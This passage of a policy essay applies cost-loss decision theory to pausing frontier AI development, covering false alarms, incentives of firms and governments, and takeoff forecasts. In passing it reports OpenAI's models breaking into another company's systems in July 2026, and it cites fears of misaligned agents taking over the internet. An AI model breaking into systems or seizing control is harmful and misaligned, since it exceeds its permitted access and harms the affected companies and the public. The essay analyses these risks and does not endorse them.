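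Extreme cases outside the laboratory look similar. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that in the town of Carnation, after repeated false alarms, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody else had come. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Overall, the evidence makes some cry-wolf effect likely, but its size is uncertain, and a single false alarm may do little.

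### Giving the probability with the warning

LeClerc and Joslyn found that people followed the advice more and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing. If the night turns out mild, a flat recommendation to salt the roads looks wrong in a way that a stated 20% chance of freezing doesn't.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared probability forecasts with recommendations in a cost–loss game. In each of 100 rounds, players could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss, some received a recommendation, some got both, and others knew only that the loss happened half of the time on average. When protection cost 75 tokens, a player who knew only the average should normally take the risk, so paying meant departing from the status quo. Probabilities were better at persuading players to depart from it,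 while recommendations were better at persuading them to keep to it. The cry-wolf effect was stronger for recommendations. Giving players both captured most of the benefit of each.

Pausing AI development would be a departure from the status quo, so these results favour a statement such as "we put the chance that a takeoff has begun at 20%, and recommend a three-month pause because our threshold is 10%". Readers would then know in advance to expect four out of five such pauses to be unnecessary. Roulston and Smith, like Keith and Mason, would have forecasters publish only probabilities and leave the decision to users. They add that a yes-or-no warning also depends on a hidden assumption about how patient users are.

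That division of labour is harder for a pause, since a national pause requires one decision for everyone. Scientists could still publish probability estimates and let the government choose the threshold. But the players in the experiment received correct probabilities, which nobody can guarantee for a takeoff.

### Three letters about AI

Critics of a new call for a pause sometimes say that people have heard such warnings before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The letter claimed that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks and that companies were racing to build systems nobody could reliably understand or control. It did not claim that a takeoff had begun,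 and it gave no date for a catastrophe.

No industry-wide pause followed the letter, so it can't be a false alarm in the cost–loss sense, which requires someone to pause. Nobody can score it as a failed forecast either. The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the named area within the stated time, but the letter specified no event or deadline, and its six months were only the proposed length of the pause.

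The years since then still provide some evidence. If training more powerful models had carried a 10% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of reaching November 2026 without one would have been about 68%. Someone who was evenly divided between that view and the view that there was no risk should have lowered her credence in the first from 50% to about 40%. This is a small update, and someone who expected danger only from much stronger models should hardly update at all.

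The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement listed dangers ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. Because it sets conditions for developing such AI and does not announce that a disaster has started, the absence of a disaster so far does not make it a false alarm. Critics can still argue that the conditions are too strict or the dangers exaggerated.

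The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for even less. Nolan reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They were concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. The letter claimed that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked only for help in developing them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause. If nobody ever needs these tools, the money spent on them will have been wasted, but developing them will not have been a false alarm.

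Some later statements are easier to check because they include a deadline. In November 2026, Paul Christiano wrote of a "reasonable chance" of catastrophe or a seizure of power within six months, but he didn't give a probability. If six months pass without either, many people will say he was wrong, even though, if he meant 10%, he thought that outcome was 90% likely.

No study seems to have measured the same people's trust in AI warnings before and after any of these letters. The indirect evidence doesn't suggest fatigue. In the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, the median estimate of extreme risk doubled between the 2023 round and the next, although few researchers answered the later one. In 2026 senior executives signed a letter about slowing AI down, but they did so just after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Stronger evidence of danger could have hidden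 a loss of trust. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow a fixed group of officials or voters and compare those who knew of the earlier calls with those who didn't.

### False alarms, near misses and prevented harm

If no visible harm follows a warning, the prediction may have been wrong, the danger may have narrowly missed, or the precaution may have worked. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, about 41% described a warning issued for a good reason, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described one issued without a good reason, and some of them spoke of being lied to. People who make this distinction may forgive a pause that followed strong evidence more readily than one that followed a rumour, even if both were unnecessary.

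In a near miss, the danger is real, but luck or a late response prevents most of the harm. OpenAI's July 2026 break-in was a near miss for AI security, since Nolan reports that the company under attack detected and contained it. It was a near miss for a takeoff only if a self-sustaining loop was also under way. It would be equally mistaken to treat the break-in as proof of a takeoff or its limited damage as proof that the models were safe.

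Prevented harm is the hardest outcome to recognise. A grower who heats her orchard can read a thermometer outside it and see that the crop would have frozen, but no comparable measurement shows what would have happened without a pause. Suppose a government with a 20% credence in a takeoff pauses, and the pause averts 47% of the loss. If a fifth of unpaused takeoffs end in catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is about 89% with a takeoff and the pause, and 100% without a takeoff. Even if any catastrophe would have come during the pause, a year without one should lower the government's credence only to about 18%. If the pause worked perfectly, such a year would provide no evidence about whether a takeoff was under way.

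Officials could reduce the confusion by listing in advance what evidence they would expect if an alarm were true and if it were false, as intelligence analysts do. If each internal model had improved research less than the last, that would suggest a false alarm, but the absence of a disaster alone would not.

### How far the comparison with tornadoes goes

People in a tornado-prone county may hear several warnings a year from the same agency and learn the outcome of each the same day. Calls to pause AI are rare and come from different groups, and it may take years to learn whether they were right. People therefore have much less chance to learn that a particular source is unreliable, but they can also treat one quiet year as a false alarm from everyone who has worried about AI.

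Sheltering from a storm takes a family a few minutes, and each family decides for itself. Pausing AI development, by contrast, could cost a large share of a year's economic growth, and a small number of officials and executives would decide whether to do it. They can study the evidence more closely than a family can during a storm, but some of them also have financial reasons to dismiss it.

Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a group's alarms are right half of the time or a tenth of the time. She should give its first alarm a 30% chance of being right. For the next alarm, that chance falls to 24% after one confirmed false alarm, 19% after two and 16% after three. If her threshold for a pause is 20%, she should stop responding after two false alarms. If it is 5%, she should never stop, because even a group that is right a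 tenth of the time is above the threshold. With a low threshold, a few false alarms don't justify ignoring the next warning, but people may ignore it anyway.

The cost–loss model can include that reaction as part of the cost of a false alarm. Let *r* be the chance that a later pause will be needed, and *d* the amount by which a false alarm now lowers the chance that people will agree to it. The added cost is *rd*(*L* − *C*), because a successful later pause would avert *L* at a cost of *C*. The table uses the middle estimates of *C* and *L* and assumes *r* is 30%.

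| Fall in the chance that people heed the next warning | Added cost of a false alarm (% of a year's output) | Threshold for pausing now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.75% |
| 3.4 points | 4 | 2.7% |
| 20 points | 24 | 7.2% |
| 50 points | 59 | 14% |

The 3.4-point fall comes from applying Trainor and colleagues' result to a ten-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm ratio, for people who would otherwise respond 80% of the time. The larger falls are invented. Even a fall of 50 points leaves the threshold far below 58%, partly because the calculation assumes people would still obey the present pause.

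A fall of 20 points raises the threshold only from 28% to 31% under the low estimate of *L*, a quarter of a year's output. Lost trust does less harm when the later disaster would be smaller, so concern about crying wolf should weigh most with people who think a takeoff would be very dangerous. They also expect the greatest losses from waiting. Missed events can damage trust too, since Ripberger and colleagues found that people judge a warning system by its misses as well as its false alarms.

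## Why developers, governments and the public have different ratios

The thresholds so far are based on everyone's costs and losses, but nobody decides on behalf of the whole world. A company's directors worry about customers who might leave, a president about a rival country catching up, and a cancer patient about a cure that comes too late. They could all apply the cost–loss rule correctly to their own costs and losses and still reach different thresholds.

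### What a developer pays and what it risks

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers pausing alone for three months, which would cost it $50 billion. Rivals would gain $40 billion of that in business, so the world would lose only $10 billion. If a takeoff has begun, the company's models have a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion and wipes out the company. The pause lowers that chance to 10%. All of these figures are invented, although $1 trillion is roughly the expected value of Anthropic given in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

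The pause costs the world $10 billion and, if a takeoff has begun, saves it an average of $1 trillion, so society's threshold is 10/1,000, or 1%. The same pause costs the company $50 billion and would save it $100 billion, a tenth of its value, so the company's threshold is 50/100, or 50%. The company's threshold is 50 times as high because its cost is five times the world's and its savings are a tenth as large.

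A pause could quickly become expensive for a developer, as Anthropic's accounts show. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a pause delayed another 45% increase by three months, the company would sell about $7.6 billion less in that time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) also reports that one set of computing contracts will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which the company expected in December. Three months of that is more than half of the third quarter's revenue, though the chips could serve customers during a pause. Falling behind its rivals may hurt the company most, since Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to them unless it automates its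 own research.

### Liability, shared pauses and secure leads

In this example, making companies pay for the damage they cause would not bring the two thresholds closer together. The disaster already destroys the company, and a court can't collect $10 trillion from a company that was worth $1 trillion.

Liability matters more for smaller disasters. If a disaster did $500 billion of damage and lost the company $100 billion in business, then without liability a pause would save the company an average of $10 billion, too little for it ever to pause. If the company also had to pay for all the damage, a pause would save it an average of $60 billion and its threshold would be 83%. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules, under which companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care. These rules encourage care more than pausing, because a careful company might owe nothing. He and Mowshowitz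 both think liability can't ensure safety without regulation.

A pause that binds every company has a much larger effect, because customers then have no better model to switch to. The company loses only the $10 billion that the world loses, and its threshold falls to 10%. The pause also protects the company from other companies' mistakes. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If the company has one equally dangerous rival, and a disaster at that rival would halve the company's value, a shared pause saves the company another $50 billion.

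A secure lead has a similar but weaker effect. If the company's models are so far ahead that it would keep three-quarters of the business it would otherwise lose, pausing alone costs it $20 billion.

| Situation | Cost to the company ($ billion) | Expected loss averted ($ billion) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses alone | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Pauses alone with a secure lead | 20 | 100 | 20% |
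| Everyone must pause | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Everyone must pause, and a rival's disaster would hurt it too | 10 | 150 | 7% |
| *Society's threshold for the solo pause* | *10* | *1,000* | *1%* |

### Owners and staff would die too

The example limits the company's loss to its market value. If the disaster were human extinction, the company's owners and employees would also die, so they might be as cautious as anyone else.

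An employee with $5 million in company shares would lose 5% of that, or $250,000, from a pause. If a takeoff has begun, the pause removes a 10% chance that she loses both her shares and her life. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so removing that risk is worth 10% of $15 million, or $1.5 million, to her. Her threshold is $250,000 divided by $1.5 million, or 17%, far below the company's 50%.

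But an American who owns no shares would lose only about $30 from a pause, even if the world's whole $10 billion loss fell on Americans. The pause removes the same 10% chance of death, which is worth $1 million, so his threshold is 0.003%. Both people would lose about as much from extinction, but a pause would cost the employee thousands of times more money.

She may value her life at more than $10 million, since she is rich. At $50 million, her threshold would be under 5%. She may also care about her children, or about humanity. But Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, which the example leaves out. The objection is right that fear for their own lives should make developers more cautious than their financial interests alone would, but it doesn't make their interests the same as everyone else's.

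A company that cared only about humanity might still refuse to pause alone. If a rival would cause the same extinction a few months later, a solo pause would avert almost nothing. This low effectiveness raises society's threshold for pausing as much as the company's.

### Governments: rivals, elections and security

A government that counts only its own citizens may bear a different share of the cost of a pause than of the loss from a takeoff. Suppose the United States would bear half the cost of a worldwide pause, because the leading companies are American, but only a quarter of the loss, in line with its share of world output. Its threshold would then be twice the world's, or 3.5% with the middle estimates. A country with no frontier companies that bears 1% of the cost and 2% of the loss has a threshold of about 0.9%.

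Rivalry can raise a threshold much further. A government might think that pausing alone would give a rival a 20% chance of overtaking it, and that being overtaken would be half as bad as a catastrophe. Pausing then has an expected cost equal to 10% of the loss from a catastrophe. If pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from a takeoff by ten percentage points, the threshold is 100%, before counting economic costs. If an agreement with inspections lowered the chance of being overtaken to 2%, the threshold would fall to 10%.

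*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that takes that slogan literally regards losing the race as a disaster comparable to the one a pause is meant to prevent. According to the same article, Xi Jinping called the American proposal for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

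Amodei shares some of the White House's concern. He has insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Seven of IFP's 23 recommendations are likewise meant to extend the American lead, partly to give the government more time to manage the risks. With a longer lead, the United States gives up less by pausing alone, just as a company does. But the same restrictions may make a joint pause harder to negotiate, because China sees them as the real purpose of the proposal.

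Elections can also raise a government's threshold for pausing. A recession caused by a pause would come at once, but much of the benefit might come after the next election, and voters can't see a disaster that didn't happen. If an official counts only the fifth of the averted loss that falls within her term, her threshold rises fivefold, from 1.75% to about 9%. The effect is weaker if the danger is close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months, which is within most current leaders' terms.

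A visible disaster could also push officials who had acted too late to respond too harshly. IFP fears that if serious risks appear before governments have prepared, the public will demand action and leaders will adopt badly designed or draconian measures.

National security affects both the cost and the loss in the ratio. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that AI already strengthens national security, including defence against cyberattacks. A pause would delay such improvements, a cost that revenue figures don't capture. But a government also has more to lose than a company if spies steal a powerful model, so it may value a pause that gives developers time to improve their security.

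The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to pause AI development requires both governments to overcome these incentives. For that reason, Semafor's reviewer wrote that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale." Kokotajlo accepts that the audience probably won't listen, but he told Axios for *First look* that it is still good to recommend what would actually help.

### The old and the young

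Members of the public also differ in what they would lose from a delay. Bostrom argues that, from self-interest alone, old, sick or poor people should prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence than young, healthy and comfortable people should. The old and sick are more likely to die waiting, and people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain.

His simple model shows how large the difference can be. As before, a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and success gives each survivor an average of 1,400 more years. The table shows how far a one-year pause would have to lower that 20% risk to be worthwhile for different people.

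| Chance of dying during the year | Reduction in launch risk needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07% (a healthy 20-year-old) | None |
| 2.5% (the average person in the model) | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 9 percentage points |
| 50% | No reduction is enough |

No single pause can serve both the 20-year-old and someone with an even chance of dying within the year. The 20-year-old loses nothing by waiting, because her risk of death is already as low as it would be after a successful launch. The other person should oppose the pause even if it would make the launch completely safe, because his 50% risk of dying while he waits is higher than the 20% risk of launching now.

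These results depend on the assumption that superintelligence would quickly make old and sick people young and healthy. If it helped only people who were still healthy, the dying would gain little from an early launch, and the disagreement would mostly disappear.

A government also has to decide how much weight to give each group. Bostrom considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, and finds that it usually favours an earlier launch because the old, sick and poor count for more. The result reverses if a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer, which he calls the "full cup" view. The young then have the stronger claim because a failed launch could stop them from reaching 70.

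He rejects this view, partly because old people seem to disagree with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that they value staying alive, and it may also suggest that many would hesitate to risk their remaining time on a launch, even for a chance of youth.

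Opinion polls can't easily test the theory. Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match their narrow interests. Age groups may differ in how dangerous they think AI is, a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and people may give the answer that sounds respectable. A poll showing that older people support a pause more than younger people therefore wouldn't refute his argument about what is in their interest. Support for a pause also doesn't show how much risk someone would accept. One voter may think a takeoff is nearly certain and a pause would be costly, while another thinks a takeoff is unlikely and a pause would cost almost nothing, yet both could give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. A useful poll would ask separately how likely a takeoff is, what a pause would cost the respondent, and how much safer a pause would have to make AI to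 justify that cost.

### What the pauses of 2026 reveal

Actions are often better evidence of priorities than statements, and in 2026 some companies gave up competitive advantage. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said this came at a "real competitive cost" and complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

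Anthropic's delay in training its next model, announced on 30 November, is a different kind of case because no security incident prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

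Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can check the delay. It also points out that the company's shares rose by about 7% that morning, so investors did not seem to regard six weeks as a serious cost. But the post acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day. The same essay also revealed that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that this drew attention and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. We therefore can't infer the cost of the delay from the share price.

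In February 2026, however, Anthropic revised its safety policy, dropping its earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The policy no longer commits the company to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the example, in which a company with a credence of 30% would pause if it had a secure lead (a threshold of 20%) but not if it lacked one (a threshold of 50%). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although ETV Bharat reports that he also cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns.

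We can't infer from their positions on a pause that Amodei has a low ratio and Trump and Zuckerberg have high ones. A decision to pause shows only that someone's credence in a takeoff is above their ratio. If their credence was 60%, the ratio could be anything below 60%, whereas if it was 2%, the ratio must be below 2%. Similarly, someone might refuse to pause because they think a pause would be ruinous, or because they think a takeoff is very unlikely, even if they would readily accept the burden of a pause.

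Amodei could have moved from opposing a slowdown to leading the call for one without changing his view of what it would cost. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he expects a slowdown to be more effective. He also thinks AI has been improving much faster since the summer, which raises his credence, and the July break-in made him more worried about what such progress could lead to.

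We can learn more about a party's credence by comparing its decisions in different situations. If a company refuses to pause alone but would accept a pause that binds everyone, its credence probably lies between its two thresholds, which are 10% and 50% in the example. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but won't slow down much unless the whole industry does. But a company gives up nothing by making a conditional promise if the condition is never met. Tech Trenches used the phrase "never has to be kept" to describe an earlier Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival did the same.

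In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first reason applies only if some countries don't join, but the other two apply even to a worldwide pause. Amodei hasn't clearly said whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and Mowshowitz wants him to. If he would, his main objection is losing ground to rivals. If he wouldn't, he must think the lost benefits outweigh the danger removed, but outsiders would still need his estimate of the chance of catastrophe to work out his ratio.

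## Implied thresholds against published credences

Companies, governments and voters each have their own cost–loss ratio, but most public arguments about a pause concern the whole world. At that scale, the earlier estimates of cost, loss and effectiveness give thresholds that we can compare with published estimates of the chance of a takeoff.

We calculated each threshold in the table by dividing the cost of a one-year pause by the value of the risk it removes; none is a published estimate. One column uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative fall in risk from 75% to 40%. The other assumes that AI is less dangerous and a pause achieves less, with risk falling from 10% to 8%. A catastrophe costs 50 years of world output at a 2% discount rate, 20 years at 5%, and five years under the cap used earlier as a test.

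| What a catastrophe destroys | Cost of the pause | Threshold if risk falls from 75% to 40% | Threshold if risk falls from 10% to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years of world output | 1% of a year's output | 0.06% | 1% |
| 50 years of world output | 7% of a year's output | 0.4% | 7% |
| 20 years of world output | 7% of a year's output | 1% | 17.5% |
| 20 years of world output | 93% of a year's output | 13% | Never pause |
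| 5 years of world output | 7% of a year's output | 4% | 70% |
| Long lives for people now alive | 2.5% of people die waiting | 7% | Never pause |
| A billion years of future generations | One year of delay | 3 in a billion | 50 in a billion |

In the first row, removing 35 percentage points of risk is worth 17.5 years of world output, so the threshold is 0.01/17.5, or about 0.06%. The pause would have to cost 1.75 years of output for the threshold to reach 10%, and 8.75 years for it to reach 50%. The middle estimate of the cost is 7% of one year's output. Someone who accepts the row's other figures but would pause only if a takeoff were more likely than not is therefore treating a one-year pause as worse than losing eight years of world output.

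A lower discount rate reduces the threshold only if the cost of the pause is temporary. If the pause turned into a permanent ban that left output 7% lower forever, a lower rate would raise the cost and the value of the future in the same proportion, so the threshold would be 20% at a discount rate of either 2% or 5%.

The row for people now alive uses Bostrom's person-affecting assumptions and ignores the years people live before a launch. About 2.5% of people would die during the pause and miss the much longer lives that a successful launch would bring, so the threshold is 2.5/35, or about 7%. This assumes that all of them would have lived to see a success without the pause. If the alarm was false and a later launch also had a 75% chance of killing everyone, only a quarter of them would have lived to see one, and the threshold would be about 2%. If the pause lowers the risk by only two percentage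 points, more people die waiting than it saves, even if a takeoff has certainly begun.

The last row uses the values in Bostrom's 2003 paper, under which a year's delay loses about a billionth of the future. If the pause works, the threshold in this row is about 25 million times lower than the threshold for people now alive.

### Which input matters most

The middle estimates are that a fifth of unpaused takeoffs end in catastrophe, that a catastrophe costs 20 years' output, and that a pause costs 7% of a year's output and averts 47% of the loss. Together they give a threshold of 3.7%. The next table changes one input at a time, using the ranges from earlier sections.

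| Input | Range, most to least favourable to a pause | Threshold | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the pause (*C*) | 1% to 93% of a year's output | 0.5% to 49% | 93 |
| Value lost in a catastrophe (*V*) | 650 to 5 years' output | 0.1% to 15% | 130 |
| Chance that an unpaused takeoff ends in catastrophe (*q*) | 75% to 5% | 1% to 15% | 15 |
| Effectiveness (*e*) | 1 to 0.05 | 1.75% to 35% | 20 |

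*V* has the widest range, but most of that range favours a pause, so varying it changes few decisions. A person with a 20% credence in a takeoff would pause at any *V* or *q* in the table. She would refuse only if the pause cost more than 38% of a year's output or averted less than about 9% of the loss.

Under the middle estimates, someone with a 2% credence should not pause, but changing any one of the four inputs could reverse that. They should pause if pausing cost less than 3.8% of a year's output, if a catastrophe cost more than 37 years' output, if *q* were above 37%, or if the pause averted more than 88% of the loss.

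A pause's effectiveness can also fall below the range in the table. If a pause averts less than about 2% of the loss, no credence is high enough to justify it. Changing any one of the other inputs within its range can't rule out a pause, but changing two of them together can.

### Has a takeoff begun?

People who discuss whether a takeoff has begun usually answer "yes", "no" or "not yet" without giving a probability. The most detailed answer is Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, published in September 2026, two months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. They measure AI capabilities on Epoch's index and ask how much each extra point must raise the productivity of AI research for progress to accelerate itself.

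Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient every year and that the inputs to research also triple, so in the long run 1% more research effort brings 1% more efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15% to keep the loop going. They estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that each point has added only about 9% since coding agents arrived. That puts the loop at about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way, but that the loop has been getting stronger and could reach that threshold soon.

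They call the uncertainty "vast", so their answer is compatible with a substantial credence in a takeoff. Suppose the true figure has a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of two of 9%, with errors following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that it exceeds 15% is then 23%, or about 10% if the factor is 1.5 instead of two. We assumed the size of the error, but it would have to be quite small to bring the credence below the middle threshold of 3.7%.

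The 15% requirement is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. If inputs grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, each point on the index would have to add 23% to research productivity. But if algorithmic progress were now twice as fast as they assume, the requirement would fall below 8%, and the estimated 9% would be enough for a takeoff. Their shortcut is least reliable when there are signs of a takeoff, because it works best when progress is steady.

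Their comparison also holds the supply of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. This loop makes the condition for explosive growth easier to meet, but it acts more slowly than one that runs through software because companies need years to build factories and data centers.

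GovAI's September paper similarly concludes that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are likely approaching it. Its authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, have very different interests in the answer.

Other statements use different definitions. Fortune (2026) reports that in June Anthropic considered "recursive self-improvement" still ahead, by which it meant AI systems that design, build and train their successors without people driving each step. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) agreed in August that the industry had not reached that point, because people still chose the research goals and checked the results. But a takeoff doesn't require full automation. Progress could start to accelerate itself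 while people still made the important decisions, so both statements could be true even if a takeoff had begun.

Axios also quotes an industry figure who claimed, "We are in the Singularity," after remarking that AI was already superhuman at many things. A high level of ability doesn't show that progress is accelerating itself. Axios reports that Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential". A literal exponential has a constant growth rate, so it is the borderline case between a takeoff and a loop that dies out. Amodei's remarks about faster progress since the summer don't give a probability either.

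### Forecasts of when it will arrive

Numbers are much easier to find for future milestones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave one in his newsletter (*Automating AI Research*, 2026), and Kokotajlo gave another in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). IFP collects estimates from the companies and METR. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project describes what it would like governments to do and gives a date for what would happen if they didn't.

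| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its successor with no human involvement | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Full automation of AI research and development | By 2028 |
| METR's simple model | AI does over 99% of AI research tasks | By 2032 |
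| GovAI's paper, September 2026 | AI completes research projects that take people months | By mid-2028, tentatively |
| AI Futures Project's scenario | Superintelligence, if governments don't intervene | 2030 |

Forecasters on Metaculus predict when general AI will arrive, which is another step removed from automated AI research. Kokotajlo seems to have moved his date forward since July, given his November statement about 2027.

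None of these forecasts is a credence that a takeoff has begun. To get from one to the other, we need to know how often a takeoff comes before the milestone, and by how long. If a takeoff precedes the milestone by *k* months in a fraction *s* of cases, then, provided the milestone hasn't arrived yet,

$$P(\text{takeoff has begun}) = s \times P(\text{milestone arrives within } k \text{ months})$$

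If the chance of arrival is the same every month from May 2026 to the end of 2028, Clark's 60% works out to about 2.8% a month, or 29% within any 12 months. If a takeoff begins 12 months before the milestone in half of cases, the credence that one has already begun is about 15%. That credence is 8% if takeoffs begin six months before the milestone, 25% if they begin 24 months before, and zero if they begin only when the milestone arrives.

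Clark's forecast is therefore consistent with credences from zero to 25% in these examples, depending on assumptions it doesn't include. The credences would be lower if the monthly chance started small and rose later, as it would if companies still had hard problems to solve. They would be higher if the formula counted takeoffs that fade before reaching the milestone.

If a takeoff means full automation, as it does in the interview summary, Kokotajlo's forecast needs no such step, and his credence that a takeoff had already happened could be at most 50%. Under the definition used here, his credence could be higher than 50%, because progress may begin to accelerate itself long before AI does all of the research.

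### Would it be fast?

A person can be sure that a takeoff has begun and still expect it to be slow. Suppose the sum in the earlier condition for self-acceleration is 1.01, just above the critical value of one, and algorithms become three times as efficient in the first year. The growth rate would then take about 45 years to double, compared with a little over two years if the sum were 1.2. Both cases count as takeoffs, but only the second seems urgent. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* makes the same point about the economy, where growth just above the critical strength may take many decades to show in output.

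According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating once AI can do all of the research. GovAI's paper gives numbers for a similar case using a quantity called *r*, which measures whether the growth of the automated workforce outpaces the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. Progress accelerates if *r* is above one, and historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

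Both figures assume full automation, so they don't conflict with the conclusion that the loop is too weak today. GovAI's paper also describes the data as limited. A takeoff driven only by software may be impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the most extreme kind of takeoff, in which capabilities would reach infinity by some finite date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. The main constraint is how long each round of AI improving AI takes. If every round takes six months, capabilities can double in the first round, quadruple in the second and grow eightfold in the third, but they are still finite on any given date. They could reach infinity only if the rounds also shortened quickly enough, for example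 if each took half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many fit into a year. Training a large model can take three months or more, so it is hard to imagine rounds shortening like this with current methods. But Ord's argument still allows for faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite, which could be far too fast for governments.

Speed therefore affects the loss and the case for waiting rather than the credence *p*. In a fast takeoff, the loss is larger because people have less time to respond, and the case for waiting is weaker because a later pause is more likely to fail.

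### Where thresholds and credences conflict

A person can think that a takeoff has probably not begun and still have reason to pause, because the threshold for pausing is 3.7% on the middle estimates. With the error ranges above, the estimate from Cunningham and colleagues implies a credence of 10 to 23%, and most of the credences derived from Clark's forecast are 8% or more. These figures conflict most clearly with the position of people who answer "not yet" and treat that as a reason not to pause.

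Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor GovAI's paper argues for an immediate one-year pause. GovAI's paper recommends that governments get more information from the companies, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for one. Those recommendations may still be consistent with a 10% credence, even though it exceeds the 3.7% threshold, because that threshold compares pausing now with never pausing. If a later pause would have only a 10% chance of failing, and waiting would settle the question, pausing now is justified only once the credence reaches 15%, even if the pause would be fully effective. The case for preparing now and reassessing later therefore depends on the belief that a later pause would still work.

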